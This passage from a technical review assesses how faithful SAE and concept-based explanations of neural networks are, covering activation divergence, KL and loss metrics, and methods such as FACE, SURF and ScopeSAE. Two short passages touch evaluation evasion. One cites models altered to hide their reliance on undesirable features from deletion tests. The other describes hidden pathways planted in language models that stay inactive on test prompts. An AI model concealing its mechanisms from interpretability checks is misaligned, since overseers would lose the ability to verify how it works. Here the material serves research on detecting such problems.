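Earlier work tested artificial activations by their effect on the network. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) moved real activations from an early layer of a small language model towards various targets in 100 steps of length 0.5. The final layer usually changed little at first and then sharply. The researchers recorded the step at which it changed fastest, for 1,000 moves towards each kind of target.

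The targets were other real activations, samples from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, or combinations of SAE concepts. The simpler combinations replaced each active concept with one that was active about equally often. The more structured ones also imitated the angles between concepts.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic in the table is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, ranging from 0 for identical distributions to at most 1. Here it compares each set of steps with the set for real targets. In the last column, the researchers divided every move into 100 equal parts, so that distant targets did not automatically take more steps.

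| Target | Average step of fastest change | KS, fixed steps | KS, scaled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal sample, same mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| SAE concepts, similar frequency | 49.6 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| SAE concepts, similar frequency and angles | 43.5 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The normal samples match the real activations on everything the Fréchet distance measures, apart from sampling error, but GPT-2 responded to them quite differently. The sharp change required a longer move with the normal samples than with the real activations.

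Lee and Heimersheim (2024) point out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that moving an activation towards a target, as these experiments do, also removes the original activation, which has a large effect by itself. They instead moved activations along the difference between two other activations. In layer 6, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between samples from a normal distribution with matching covariance. Much of the apparent sensitivity to real activations may therefore have come from removing the original.

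This objection applies less to another result from Giglemiani and colleagues. They also varied the starting point and moved every activation towards a random target, so each move removed the activation it started from. Real activations were surrounded by wider plateaus (regions where small changes have little effect on the final layer) than any of the artificial activations, including the normal samples. This suggests that the network responds to some property of real activations beyond their mean and covariance, although the experiment covered only one layer and the last token of ten-token prompts.

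Lee and Heimersheim also revisited a finding by Wes Gurnee from earlier in 2024. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction, so the size of the error alone did not determine its effect. When Lee and Heimersheim chose random directions that followed the covariance of real activations, the predictions changed roughly as much as they did with the SAE reconstruction, although the agreement varied between layers.

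Moving activations in a completely random direction affected GPT-2's predictions less than movement that follows the covariance of real activations. Yet the completely random movement should make an activation look less natural, because more of the change falls where real activations hardly vary. This result complicates the idea that unnatural activations are the most harmful. GPT-2 appears to be more sensitive in the directions along which its activations normally vary.

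### Measuring altered activations

Researchers often alter activations on purpose to learn what a network uses them for. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, asked whether the altered activations still resemble natural ones. They tested SAE reconstructions and two other interventions:

- *Mean-difference patching* adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation.
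- *Distributed alignment search (DAS)* learns new axes for the activations so that some of them represent a chosen variable, and then copies the values on those axes from one input's activation to another's.

| Alteration | Where they applied it | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference patching | Every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 100 texts × 4 positions per layer |
| SAE reconstruction | Layer 25 of the same model | 2,000 activations |
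| DAS | One layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model | 1,000 activations |

The paper estimates the earth mover's (Wasserstein) distance on full activation vectors with the Sinkhorn approximation. The software was set to order two with a blur of 0.05, but the paper's formula uses unsquared distances, which correspond to order one, so the order of the reported values is uncertain.

In all three cases, the distance from natural activations exceeded the natural baseline. Grant and colleagues show the distances in a bar chart without exact figures. To compute the baseline, they replaced the altered activations with the natural ones that the alteration was supposed to imitate. For an SAE, these are the activations it reconstructs. Both comparisons therefore include a sampling floor. In high dimension, this floor tends to favour reconstructions with too little spread, so it cannot explain why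 the SAE reconstructions scored worse than real activations.

Some alterations are certain to produce unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates can always produce such a point unless the natural set contains every combination of its coordinate values, as a filled rectangle with sides parallel to the axes does. The averaged one-dimensional distance ignores how coordinates combine, so it could miss such points.

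### Scoring one activation at a time

A distance between collections cannot identify which activations are unusual. Grant and colleagues therefore also used measures that score each vector separately:

- **Local PCA distance** finds the main directions of variation around a natural activation, keeping at least 95% of the local variance. It then measures how far the tested vector lies outside those directions. The score is the smallest result over all natural activations.
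- **Local linear reconstruction error** finds the weighted sum of nearby natural activations that comes closest to the vector. The weights must add up to 1 but may be negative. The remaining distance is the score.
- **Kernel density** places a small bell curve on every natural activation and adds up their heights at the tested vector. The score is the negative logarithm of this density, so a high score means an unusual vector.

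Suppose the natural activations are (0, 0), (1, 0), and so on up to (10, 0), and each bell curve has width 1.

| Vector | Local PCA distance | Local linear error | Kernel density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4.5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| (4.5, 2) | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| (100, 0) | 0 | 0 | 4,052 |

The first two measures detect movement off the line but not movement far beyond its end. For example, they miss the vector (100, 0), because it lies in the main direction of variation and equals 91 × (10, 0) − 90 × (9, 0). Kernel density detects both kinds of movement, but its result depends on the chosen kernel width. None of the three measures detects a loss of spread, and neither does the OOD score for image classifiers.

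### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural activation does not always invalidate an experiment. Grant and colleagues call a divergence *harmless* if it does not affect later layers and *pernicious* if it activates pathways that the network does not use on natural inputs.

Suppose the natural activations are (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the head uses only the sign of the second coordinate. Swapping the second coordinates gives (1, 3) and (3, 1), which never occur naturally. The Wasserstein distance between the full natural and swapped distributions is 2, but the output is the same because the second coordinate is still positive. This divergence does not undermine a claim about which coordinate controls the output.

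For a pernicious case, Grant and colleagues built a small network in which an activation (*h*₁, *h*₂, *h*₃, *h*₄) feeds three hidden units:

*u*₁ = ReLU(0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)

*u*₂ = ReLU(*h*₂ − 0.5)

*u*₃ = ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The network chooses class A if the units add up to more than 0, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and mean-difference patching adds it to the class B activations to turn them into class A.

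| Activation | Values | *u*₁ | *u*₂ | *u*₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Both patches succeed. The first works only through *u*₃, which is never active on a natural input, so its success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. The second works through *u*₁, which is also active for natural class A activations. Distance to natural class A activations cannot distinguish the two cases, because each patched activation is exactly 0.87 from both natural members of class A.

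Grant and colleagues point out that the first patch stops working if one moves the activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. That mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two, which the network assigns to class B. The second patched activation has the same nearest mixture, so the correction would undo both patches, including the one that used a natural unit.

A hidden pathway can also cause errors that appear only in some contexts. Suppose a later layer chooses a third class, C, when *u*₃ plus a number from the context exceeds 1.25. On natural inputs *u*₃ is 0, so the number from the context must itself exceed 1.25. After the first patch, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tested only contexts with lower numbers would miss the error.

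Grant and colleagues propose a test to separate the two kinds of divergence. It isolates the part of an altered activation that lies outside the local directions of natural variation, then adds that part to many natural activations. If the output never changes by more than a small tolerance, they classify the divergence as harmless. They warn that the test can miss effects that depend on context. They also say that harm depends on the claim. For example, a change that cancels out within a layer is harmless to a claim about the layer's output, but may mislead a researcher studying the layer's individual units.

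Reducing the distance between altered and natural activations may still help. On an artificial task with ten classes, some versions of DAS were trained to keep the two close. Across 30 training runs, a larger earth mover's distance was associated with lower accuracy on classes outside the training set and explained 73% of the variation in that accuracy. The runs used three training objectives, and differences between them could account for part of this relationship.

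### Testing distances on planted pathways

Grant and colleagues recommended that researchers report the divergence their interventions cause and test those interventions in several contexts. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) does both. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score AI outputs, labels divergences automatically. It flags an activation if its Mahalanobis distance (distance from the mean in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations) exceeds 2. It then calls the divergence pernicious if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference in output.

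This rule has two weaknesses. First, a natural activation with 2,048 normally distributed coordinates typically has a Mahalanobis distance of about 45, so a threshold of 2 would flag almost everything if the library applied it to whole vectors of that size. Second, a patch that works through the network's normal mechanism should also have a large effect.

Checking any such rule requires cases where the true mechanism is known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created them by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. If a successful intervention failed once they switched the pathways off, it had succeeded by the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she".

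They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, where guessing gives 0.5. On the pronoun task, nearest-neighbour and local PCA distances scored only 0.21 to 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. This is probably because a small change can be enough to flip the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Neither distance scored above 0.62 on either task. Grant and colleagues' procedure scored from 0.23 to 0.87.

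Distance measures also produced false positives. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each distance threshold to catch 90% of the pernicious cases. Those thresholds also flagged 93% to nearly 100% of the changes that did not affect later layers, while Grant and colleagues' procedure flagged 4%.

Their own test instead forces each neuron in the later layers back into the range it has on natural inputs with the same output, and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of activations was unnatural, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

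Moving the later activations towards nearby natural ones before limiting the ranges takes combinations into account. This step raised the scores for these harder pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases on the larger models, but Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.48 on the pronoun task.

Keeping activations natural in later layers can also improve an intervention. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on GPT-2 with planted pathways that pushed neurons outside their ranges, nearly all its successes on the pronoun task used those pathways. Adding a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers cut that share to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not work when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but still mostly through the planted pathways.

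In the original models, which had no planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. The main exception was a restricted form of DAS on Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the verb task depended on such neurons. These figures may understate the problem, because the same check detected no more than 2.6% of successes through planted pathways that kept every neuron within its range.

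## Whether the network still gives the same outputs

Someone who uses concepts to explain a prediction needs to know whether the network would still make that prediction from the reconstructed activations. Pointwise error and distribution distance aren't enough to determine this, because both are computed without the network's head.

Suppose a layer produces two numbers. The first is 0.1 or −0.1, the second is 10 or −10, and all four combinations are equally common. The head predicts class A when the first number is positive and class B when it is negative, and it ignores the second. One method rebuilds the second number perfectly but flips the sign of the first. Another rebuilds the first perfectly but halves the second.

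| Method | MSE | Explained variance | *W*₂ | Predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the first number | 0.04 | 99.96% | 0 | 0% |
| Halves the second number | 25 | 75% | 5 | 100% |

The flipped reconstructions are the same four vectors in the same proportions as the original activations, so every distribution distance is 0. The pointwise error is also tiny, unlike in the earlier swap of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but every prediction is wrong. The method that halves the second number does far worse on both activation-level tests, yet it gets every prediction right.

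The distribution match preserves only the totals: after the flip, the network still assigns half the inputs to each class.

Kůr and colleagues' bound on the output error is too loose here to rule out a change of class. If a smooth head multiplies the first number by 10, its outputs are 1 and −1 and *L* is 10. The root mean squared error is 0.2, so the bound is 10 × 0.2 = 2, which equals the distance between the two classes' outputs.

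### Running the head on reconstructions

A direct test runs each reconstruction through the head and compares the result with the original output. The simplest score is *agreement*, the share of inputs for which the top prediction stays the same.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares all the predicted probabilities. If the network gives class *i* a probability of *p*ᵢ from the activation and *q*ᵢ from the reconstruction, then

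KL = Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ),

which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

For language models, researchers often report the *increase in loss* instead. The loss is −log of the probability that the network gives to the token that actually comes next in the text.

These scores can disagree. Suppose the original probabilities of three classes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first class is correct.

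| Probabilities from the reconstruction | Same top class | KL | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | yes | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.38, 0.42, 0.2 | no | 0.04 | +0.27 |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | yes | 0.52 | −0.59 |

The first two reconstructions have almost the same KL divergence, but only the second changes the prediction. The third has the lowest loss, but its prediction is furthest from the network's original one.

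Kumar and Ahuja accept KL and loss as ways to rank SAEs, but object that neither gives an absolute measure of how faithful a single SAE is. A common remedy is to divide the increase in loss by the damage from *zero ablation*, which replaces the activations with zeros. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, write the resulting score as

Recovered = 1 − (loss with reconstructions − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

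A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than replacing the activations with zeros scores 0. Suppose the original loss is 3, zeros raise it to 10 and reconstructions raise it to 3.1. The score is then 0.986, even though the extra loss of 0.1 means that the network gives the correct token about 10% less probability on a typical prediction. The score is high mainly because zeros raise the loss so much. The average activation would probably be a more demanding baseline, and it would match the one used for explained variance.

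### Deleting and inserting concepts

Agreement, KL and loss do not depend on the importance scores, which researchers test with *concept deletion* and *concept insertion*. *FACE* measures deletion by removing concepts from the reconstruction one by one, most important first, and plotting the network's accuracy. The deletion score is the area above the curve, so a steeper drop gives a better score. Insertion starts from a blank representation and adds the concepts back in the same order, and a faster recovery gives a better score.

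Suppose an explanation has four concepts, and deleting them in order lowers accuracy from 100% to 30%, 10%, 0% and 0%. Joining these points with straight lines gives a deletion score of 0.78. If the explanation had ranked the same four concepts badly, accuracy might fall to 95%, 90%, 30% and 0%, for a score of 0.34.

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests for two reasons. One is that nobody has established how to delete a concept without also affecting the others. The earlier worked example shows how much the choice matters. The activation was (3, 2, 2), and the concepts (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) had codes 2 and 1. Setting the first code to zero leaves (0, 1, 1). Li and colleagues instead define deletion as the smallest change to the activation that removes the concept. For a concept *v* that the method reads linearly, this gives

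*a* − (*v*·*a* / *v*·*v*) *v*,

which is (0.5, 2, −0.5) here. A head that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gives −1 after one deletion and −1.5 after the other.

Kumar and Ahuja also object that a deletion can produce activations unlike any natural one. A ReLU, for example, could never output the value −0.5 above. The network's response to such a vector may be largely unrelated to how it treats real inputs, a risk that Grant and colleagues call pernicious divergence. Kumar and Ahuja cite work in which researchers changed a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features. A deletion test on such a model could falsely indicate that it does not rely on those features.

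Li and colleagues tested how statistically consistent different scores were. They kept deletion scores, which are based on removing the concept completely, but rejected the change in loss after a tiny step along the concept. A consistent score can still measure the wrong thing, so this does not answer Kumar and Ahuja's objection.

### Training concepts to preserve the outputs

*FACE* also builds an output test into the extraction itself. The argument for doing so starts from a first-order Taylor expansion of the head,

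*g*(*â*) − *g*(*a*) ≈ *J*(*â* − *a*),

where the matrix *J* contains the head's derivatives. A small reconstruction error can cause a large change in output if *J* magnifies it. The softmax function, which turns class scores into probabilities, can make this worse. In the sign-flip example, suppose the score for class A exceeds the score for class B by 50 times the first number. An activation with 0.1 then gives class A a probability of 0.993, and one with −0.1 gives it 0.007.

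A trained network's head is fixed, so Kůr and colleagues' bound applies, and low reconstruction error gives at least loose control over the network's predictions. *FACE*'s conclusion that it offers no control is therefore too strong for trained networks.

The method minimises

½‖*A* − *UV*ᵀ‖² + λ × KL,

with no negative entries in *U* or *V*. The KL term compares the network's probabilities for *A* and *UV*ᵀ, and λ sets its weight. The usual NMF update rules cannot handle a term that depends on the head, so *FACE* uses gradient descent and resets negative entries to zero after each step.

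Its experiments compare the method with CRAFT and ICE, the two earlier methods based on plain NMF, using 25 concepts per class. These are the results for correctly classified images from ten ImageNet classes:

| Network | Method | MSE | KL | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| ResNet-34 | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| ResNet-34 | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
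| MobileNetV2 | ICE | 0.117 | 0.469 | 0.916 | 0.346 |
| MobileNetV2 | CRAFT | 0.191 | 0.400 | 0.886 | 0.646 |
| MobileNetV2 | FACE | 0.180 | 0.221 | 0.974 | 0.882 |

On ResNet-34, MSE ranks the methods in exactly the opposite order to KL. The reversal between ICE and CRAFT may be partly an artefact of the data they factorised. Both minimise squared error with NMF, so the large gap between their MSEs suggests that they factorised different data, probably single grid positions for ICE and averages over positions for CRAFT.

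The clearest failures appear in individual classes. ResNet-34 correctly classified every original picture of a train from COCO, another collection of labelled images, but its accuracy fell to 40% with CRAFT's reconstructions, while it stayed at 100% with FACE's. For English springers, a breed of dog, CRAFT and ICE preserved the top prediction but had a high KL, so measuring only agreement would have missed the change.

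FACE's low KL is partly a sign that the fitting worked, as a low squared error is for ordinary NMF. The insertion and deletion scores are more independent evidence because the method does not optimise them directly, but they have the weaknesses that Kumar and Ahuja describe. *FACE* includes no study of whether people understand the new concepts.

### What the bound covers

The theoretical guarantee in *FACE* comes from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far two sets of probabilities can differ:

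Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ| ≤ √(2 × KL).

For the reconstruction that raised the correct class from 0.5 to 0.9, the left side is 0.8 and the right side is 1.02. The left side cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative once the KL divergence reaches 2.

The inequality holds for any two sets of probabilities, so it also applies to CRAFT, ICE or a method with no KL penalty. It does not guarantee that KL will be small. To compute KL, a researcher must run the head on both the activations and the reconstructions, and can then calculate the exact difference in probabilities instead of a bound on it. *FACE* measured an average difference of 0.532 with an average KL of 0.302, for which the bound is 0.777.

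A bound on the average KL divergence limits only the average difference in outputs, so predictions for some inputs may change much more. The bound also applies only to the final probabilities, so it doesn't show that the concepts or their importance scores are correct.

The same experiment raises doubts about what the penalty contributes. *FACE* varied λ on ImageNet with ResNet-34:

| λ | KL | Measured difference | Pinsker bound |
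|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.302 | 0.532 | 0.777 |
| 0.1 | 0.420 | 0.713 | 0.916 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.781 | 0.976 |
| 100,000 | 1.744 | 1.545 | 1.868 |

A λ of 10⁻²⁵ makes the penalty far too small to affect the fit, yet KL is the same as at 10⁻⁵, the value *FACE* uses for ImageNet when it varies the number of concepts. Larger penalties made KL worse. The advantage over CRAFT on ImageNet may therefore come from the starting values or the optimiser rather than the penalty. This experiment does not exactly match the main comparison, which gives a KL of 0.220 for the same network. The penalty may matter more on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, where *FACE* used a λ of 100,000 when it varied the number of concepts. Its main comparison on CelebA with ResNet-34 gives a KL of 0.021, against 0.110 for CRAFT.

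### Can a reader get from the explanation to the output?

Even a perfect KL score may not show that an explanation accounts for the prediction. The test multiplies the codes by concept vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries and runs the network's own head on the result, but someone reading the explanation sees only which concepts are present and how important they are.

Kumar and Ahuja formalise this difference by defining faithfulness through two choices. A *surrogate* is a rule that calculates an output from the explanation, and a *metric* measures how far this output is from the network's. They argue that the surrogate should be simple enough to represent the reader's own reasoning and should use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores. They also argue that the metric should cover all classes, not only the predicted one.

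Running the head on reconstructions fails on the first two counts. Their alternative, SURF, adds up the codes weighted by importance:

predicted score for a class = Σ importance of concept *k* for that class × code of concept *k*.

In the worked example with codes 2 and 1, the head that subtracts the second coordinate from the first outputs 1. If the explanation gives the concepts importances of 1 and −1, SURF also predicts 1. If the explanation wrongly gives both concepts an importance of 1, SURF predicts 3, while the head's output for the reconstruction is still 1.

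SURF reports the average error in the class scores and an earth mover's distance (EMD) between the class probabilities. Because the EMD treats all classes as equally far apart, it equals half of Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ| and ranges from 0 to 1. It compares two predictions, *p* and *q*, for one input and is unrelated to the distances between collections of activations.

To compare faithfulness measures with each other, Kumar and Ahuja constructed explanations whose relative quality they knew. The network was a ResNet-50 trained to recognise the objects in Caltech-101, a collection of about 100 categories. The "perfect" explanation took its concepts and importances directly from the weights of the final layer. A second version kept the concepts but used random importances, and a third made both random. A sensible measure should give increasing errors. The table shows the EMD with three surrogates:

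| Surrogate | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| Reconstruction and head (ICE) | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| Learned network and head (ConceptSHAP) | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ConceptSHAP, an earlier extraction method, evaluates its concepts by training a small network to rebuild the activations from them. In this test, that network had a million parameters, and with it the random explanation scored far better than the perfect one. A network with that much capacity may score well whatever concepts it receives.

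This comparison favors SURF, because the perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF assumes. The ICE surrogate's failure is also more limited than it seems, because ICE's test was never meant to assess importance scores. The study does show that agreement between predicted classes is a weak metric. With random importances, SURF's predicted class matched the network's 97.5% of the time, even though the EMD was 0.862.

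ICE's zero in the first column also shows that an error in the reconstructed activations can leave the network's output unchanged. The surrogate rebuilt each 2,048-number activation from a single direction per class and discarded nearly everything else, but it still reproduced the network's output exactly.

### Benchmark results

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven extraction methods, each with five concepts per class. Three of the methods are new to this report. CDISCO finds concepts with the singular value decomposition, which is closely related to PCA. MCD lets each concept span several directions, and HU-MCD applies the same idea to segments of images. The SAE had 505 concepts in total and used five at a time.

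| Method | Error in class scores | EMD | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

The paper concludes that none of the methods is faithful. Even the best result, an EMD of 0.195 for the SAE, means that about a fifth of the probability is on the wrong classes. The SAE also had the lowest EMD on InceptionV3 (0.226) and VGG11 (0.567), but its agreement on VGG11 was only 62.4%, compared with 93.7% for ICE. When the task was predicting people's ages from photographs, the SAE's estimates differed from the network's by an average of 3.67 years. The network's own average error was 5.14 years.

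Some of the poor scores come from using importances for a purpose they were not designed for. CRAFT's Sobol indices, for example, cannot be negative, so a linear surrogate built from them adds to a class's score even for concepts that lower it. The resulting poor score is a fair criticism of CRAFT's explanations if readers add up the concepts' importances, but it doesn't mean that CRAFT found the wrong concepts. Most of the methods also learn concepts from images of one class, while SURF applies them to images of every class.

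Kumar and Ahuja make a separate argument against reconstruction error. They write that it is useful but has no clear mapping to prediction error, so a researcher cannot tell whether a given MSE is large. Every distribution distance has the same problem. Kumar and Ahuja add that reconstructing an activation may require concepts that the prediction does not need.

The experiment with different numbers of concepts supports this. Adding concepts cannot raise the lowest achievable reconstruction error, yet for CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE it barely helped or made at least one of SURF's scores worse. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off.

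SURF applies only when the chosen layer feeds directly into a linear classifier. Researchers most often use SAEs on middle layers of language models, where the output is not a linear function of the concepts. For these layers, the standard output test is still to run the rest of the network on the reconstruction.

### Do explanations help someone predict the network?

Another way to test an explanation is to show it to someone and ask them to predict what the network will do. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) automated this test by using language models in place of people. The language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, received a description of a text-classification task and a list of the important concepts for each class, along with the words that activated each concept most strongly. In some versions it also saw 20 example texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicted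 the classifier's answers for 20 new texts, without any explanation of those texts.

A capable simulator might ignore the concepts and solve the classification task itself. The researchers therefore chose samples so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. In some experiments they also replaced class names such as "Surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". Explanations clearly helped only when the names were hidden.

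Across four datasets and 24,560 experiments with GPT-4o-mini, NMF ranked first. SAEs and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions, tied for second. PCA and the singular value decomposition ranked lower than giving no explanation.

This result casts doubt on reconstruction error as a criterion, because PCA has the lowest squared error possible for a given number of directions. However, the number of concepts was chosen separately for each method, so PCA may not have had the lowest error in every comparison. PCA's low ranking also depended on the data. In a smaller set of experiments on the two datasets with more than two classes, it ranked just above no explanation for all three simulators. NMF ranked first in those experiments too.

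Poché and colleagues also compared the simulator's accuracy with eleven other measures. It correlated positively with all four measures of faithfulness (activation reconstruction, error in the class scores, KL, and completeness, which is ConceptSHAP's accuracy-based score) and negatively with the explanation's complexity. More useful explanations therefore tend to reconstruct activations better, but they also tend to be simpler, which may be why PCA does poorly. None of the eleven measures was a distance between distributions, so the study did not test whether a distribution match predicts usefulness.

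The simulators were all 2024 models, and the researchers say there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way. Their SAEs also lacked later architectural improvements, so SAEs may deserve a higher ranking.

### When output tests mislead

A wrong reconstruction can still give the right output if its errors cancel. This happened earlier with the reconstruction (102, 101, 3), because the head subtracts one wrong number from another. Errors can also cancel when the change in loss is averaged over inputs. If reconstructions lower the loss by 0.5 on one token and raise it by 0.5 on the next, the average change is zero, although both predictions changed. KL divergence is never negative, so it cannot cancel across inputs, but it still does not detect errors that cancel inside the head.

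Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, make a similar point about individual concepts. They studied whether SAEs still work after pruning removes some of a language model's weights. They argue that an SAE could score 0.99 on the standard tests of reconstruction and loss even if 5% of the concepts behaved incorrectly, as long as the others compensated. They therefore also checked whether a concept such as "starts with S" was still active on the right words, and whether deleting a concept still had its intended effect without damaging others.

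A reconstruction error may also leave the head's output unchanged on the tested inputs but change it on others. Suppose the head in the sign-flip example has a third class, which it outputs whenever the second number exceeds 12. In the test data this number is always 10 or −10, so the method that halves it preserves the class of every test input. The head assigns a new input with a value of 14 to the third class, but it assigns the reconstruction, which has a value of 7, to class A or B.

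Another weakness of the loss is that a reconstruction can lower it by changing the network's outputs. Zeng and colleagues trained an SAE on several layers of a small Llama model. For each token, their method selects the layer to which the prediction is most sensitive, replaces the activation there with its reconstruction, and runs the other layers as usual. The table compares this SAE with two others, all three with 64 active concepts. RouteSAE also selects a layer for each token, but learns to do so by minimising reconstruction error.

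| SAE | Normalised squared error | KL | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.13 | 109 | +0.10 |
| RouteSAE | 0.17 | 83 | +0.11 |
| ScopeSAE | 0.24 | 495 | −0.20 |

The model predicted the next token better with ScopeSAE's reconstructions than with its own activations, giving a Recovered score of 1.03. Choosing the layer requires a target token, so the correct answer could have leaked into the result. The researchers ruled this out by using the model's own top prediction as the target, which gave almost the same improvement.

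Zeng and colleagues interpret the high KL divergence as a sign of sharper predictions rather than damage, because moving probability towards the correct token necessarily changes the output. When they retrained the decoder to reduce KL, KL fell to 98, but the improvement disappeared and the loss rose by 0.07.

Sharper predictions probably explain only a small part of the KL. The values in the table seem to be totals over whole texts, because the researchers' KL formula for retraining divides by the number of texts, not tokens. With 512 tokens per text, a KL of 495 would be about 0.97 per token. Raising the correct token's probability from 0.5 to 0.61 lowers the loss by 0.2, but requires a KL of only 0.025 per token if the other probabilities shrink in proportion.

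The cause hardly matters for explaining the model, because a faithful reconstruction should reproduce the model's mistakes. Zeng and colleagues found that restoring the part of the activation that ScopeSAE had discarded, apart from its component along the prediction gradient, raised the loss by 0.33. That discarded part affected the model's predictions, so an explanation that omits it is incomplete, even if the model performs better without it.

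### What an activation-level test still adds

In the ScopeSAE comparison, the squared error was nearly twice TopK's, so it indicated a problem, as KL did, while the loss indicated an improvement. Two older types of SAE in the same study showed the same pattern, with a squared error of 0.36 and a KL of about 650. The comparison is imperfect because the SAEs reconstruct activations from different layers, but pointwise error was evidently a better guide to changes in the output than the loss was.

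A middle layer of a language model affects many later computations, and a test on one collection of text checks only some of them. A small pointwise error limits the change in all of them, including the untested ones, as long as the later layers do not magnify the error too much. In the example with a third class, the MSE of 25 would have revealed the problem before any input reached the threshold of 12.

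Researchers can make pointwise error more relevant to the outputs by weighting each direction by the head's sensitivity to it. With the smooth head that multiplies the first number by 10 and ignores the second, the weighted error is 2 for the method that flips the first number and 0 for the method that halves the second, so it correctly ranks the halving method as better. The same weighting does not help a distribution distance. The flipped reconstructions are the same set of vectors as the activations, so the distance between them is 0 whatever the weights.

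A distribution distance is more useful in deletion tests, where researchers can use it to compare the edited activations with natural ones that lack the concept. If it exposed impossible values such as −0.5, they could discard or repair unnatural deletions before interpreting the network's response, which would partly address Kumar and Ahuja's second objection.
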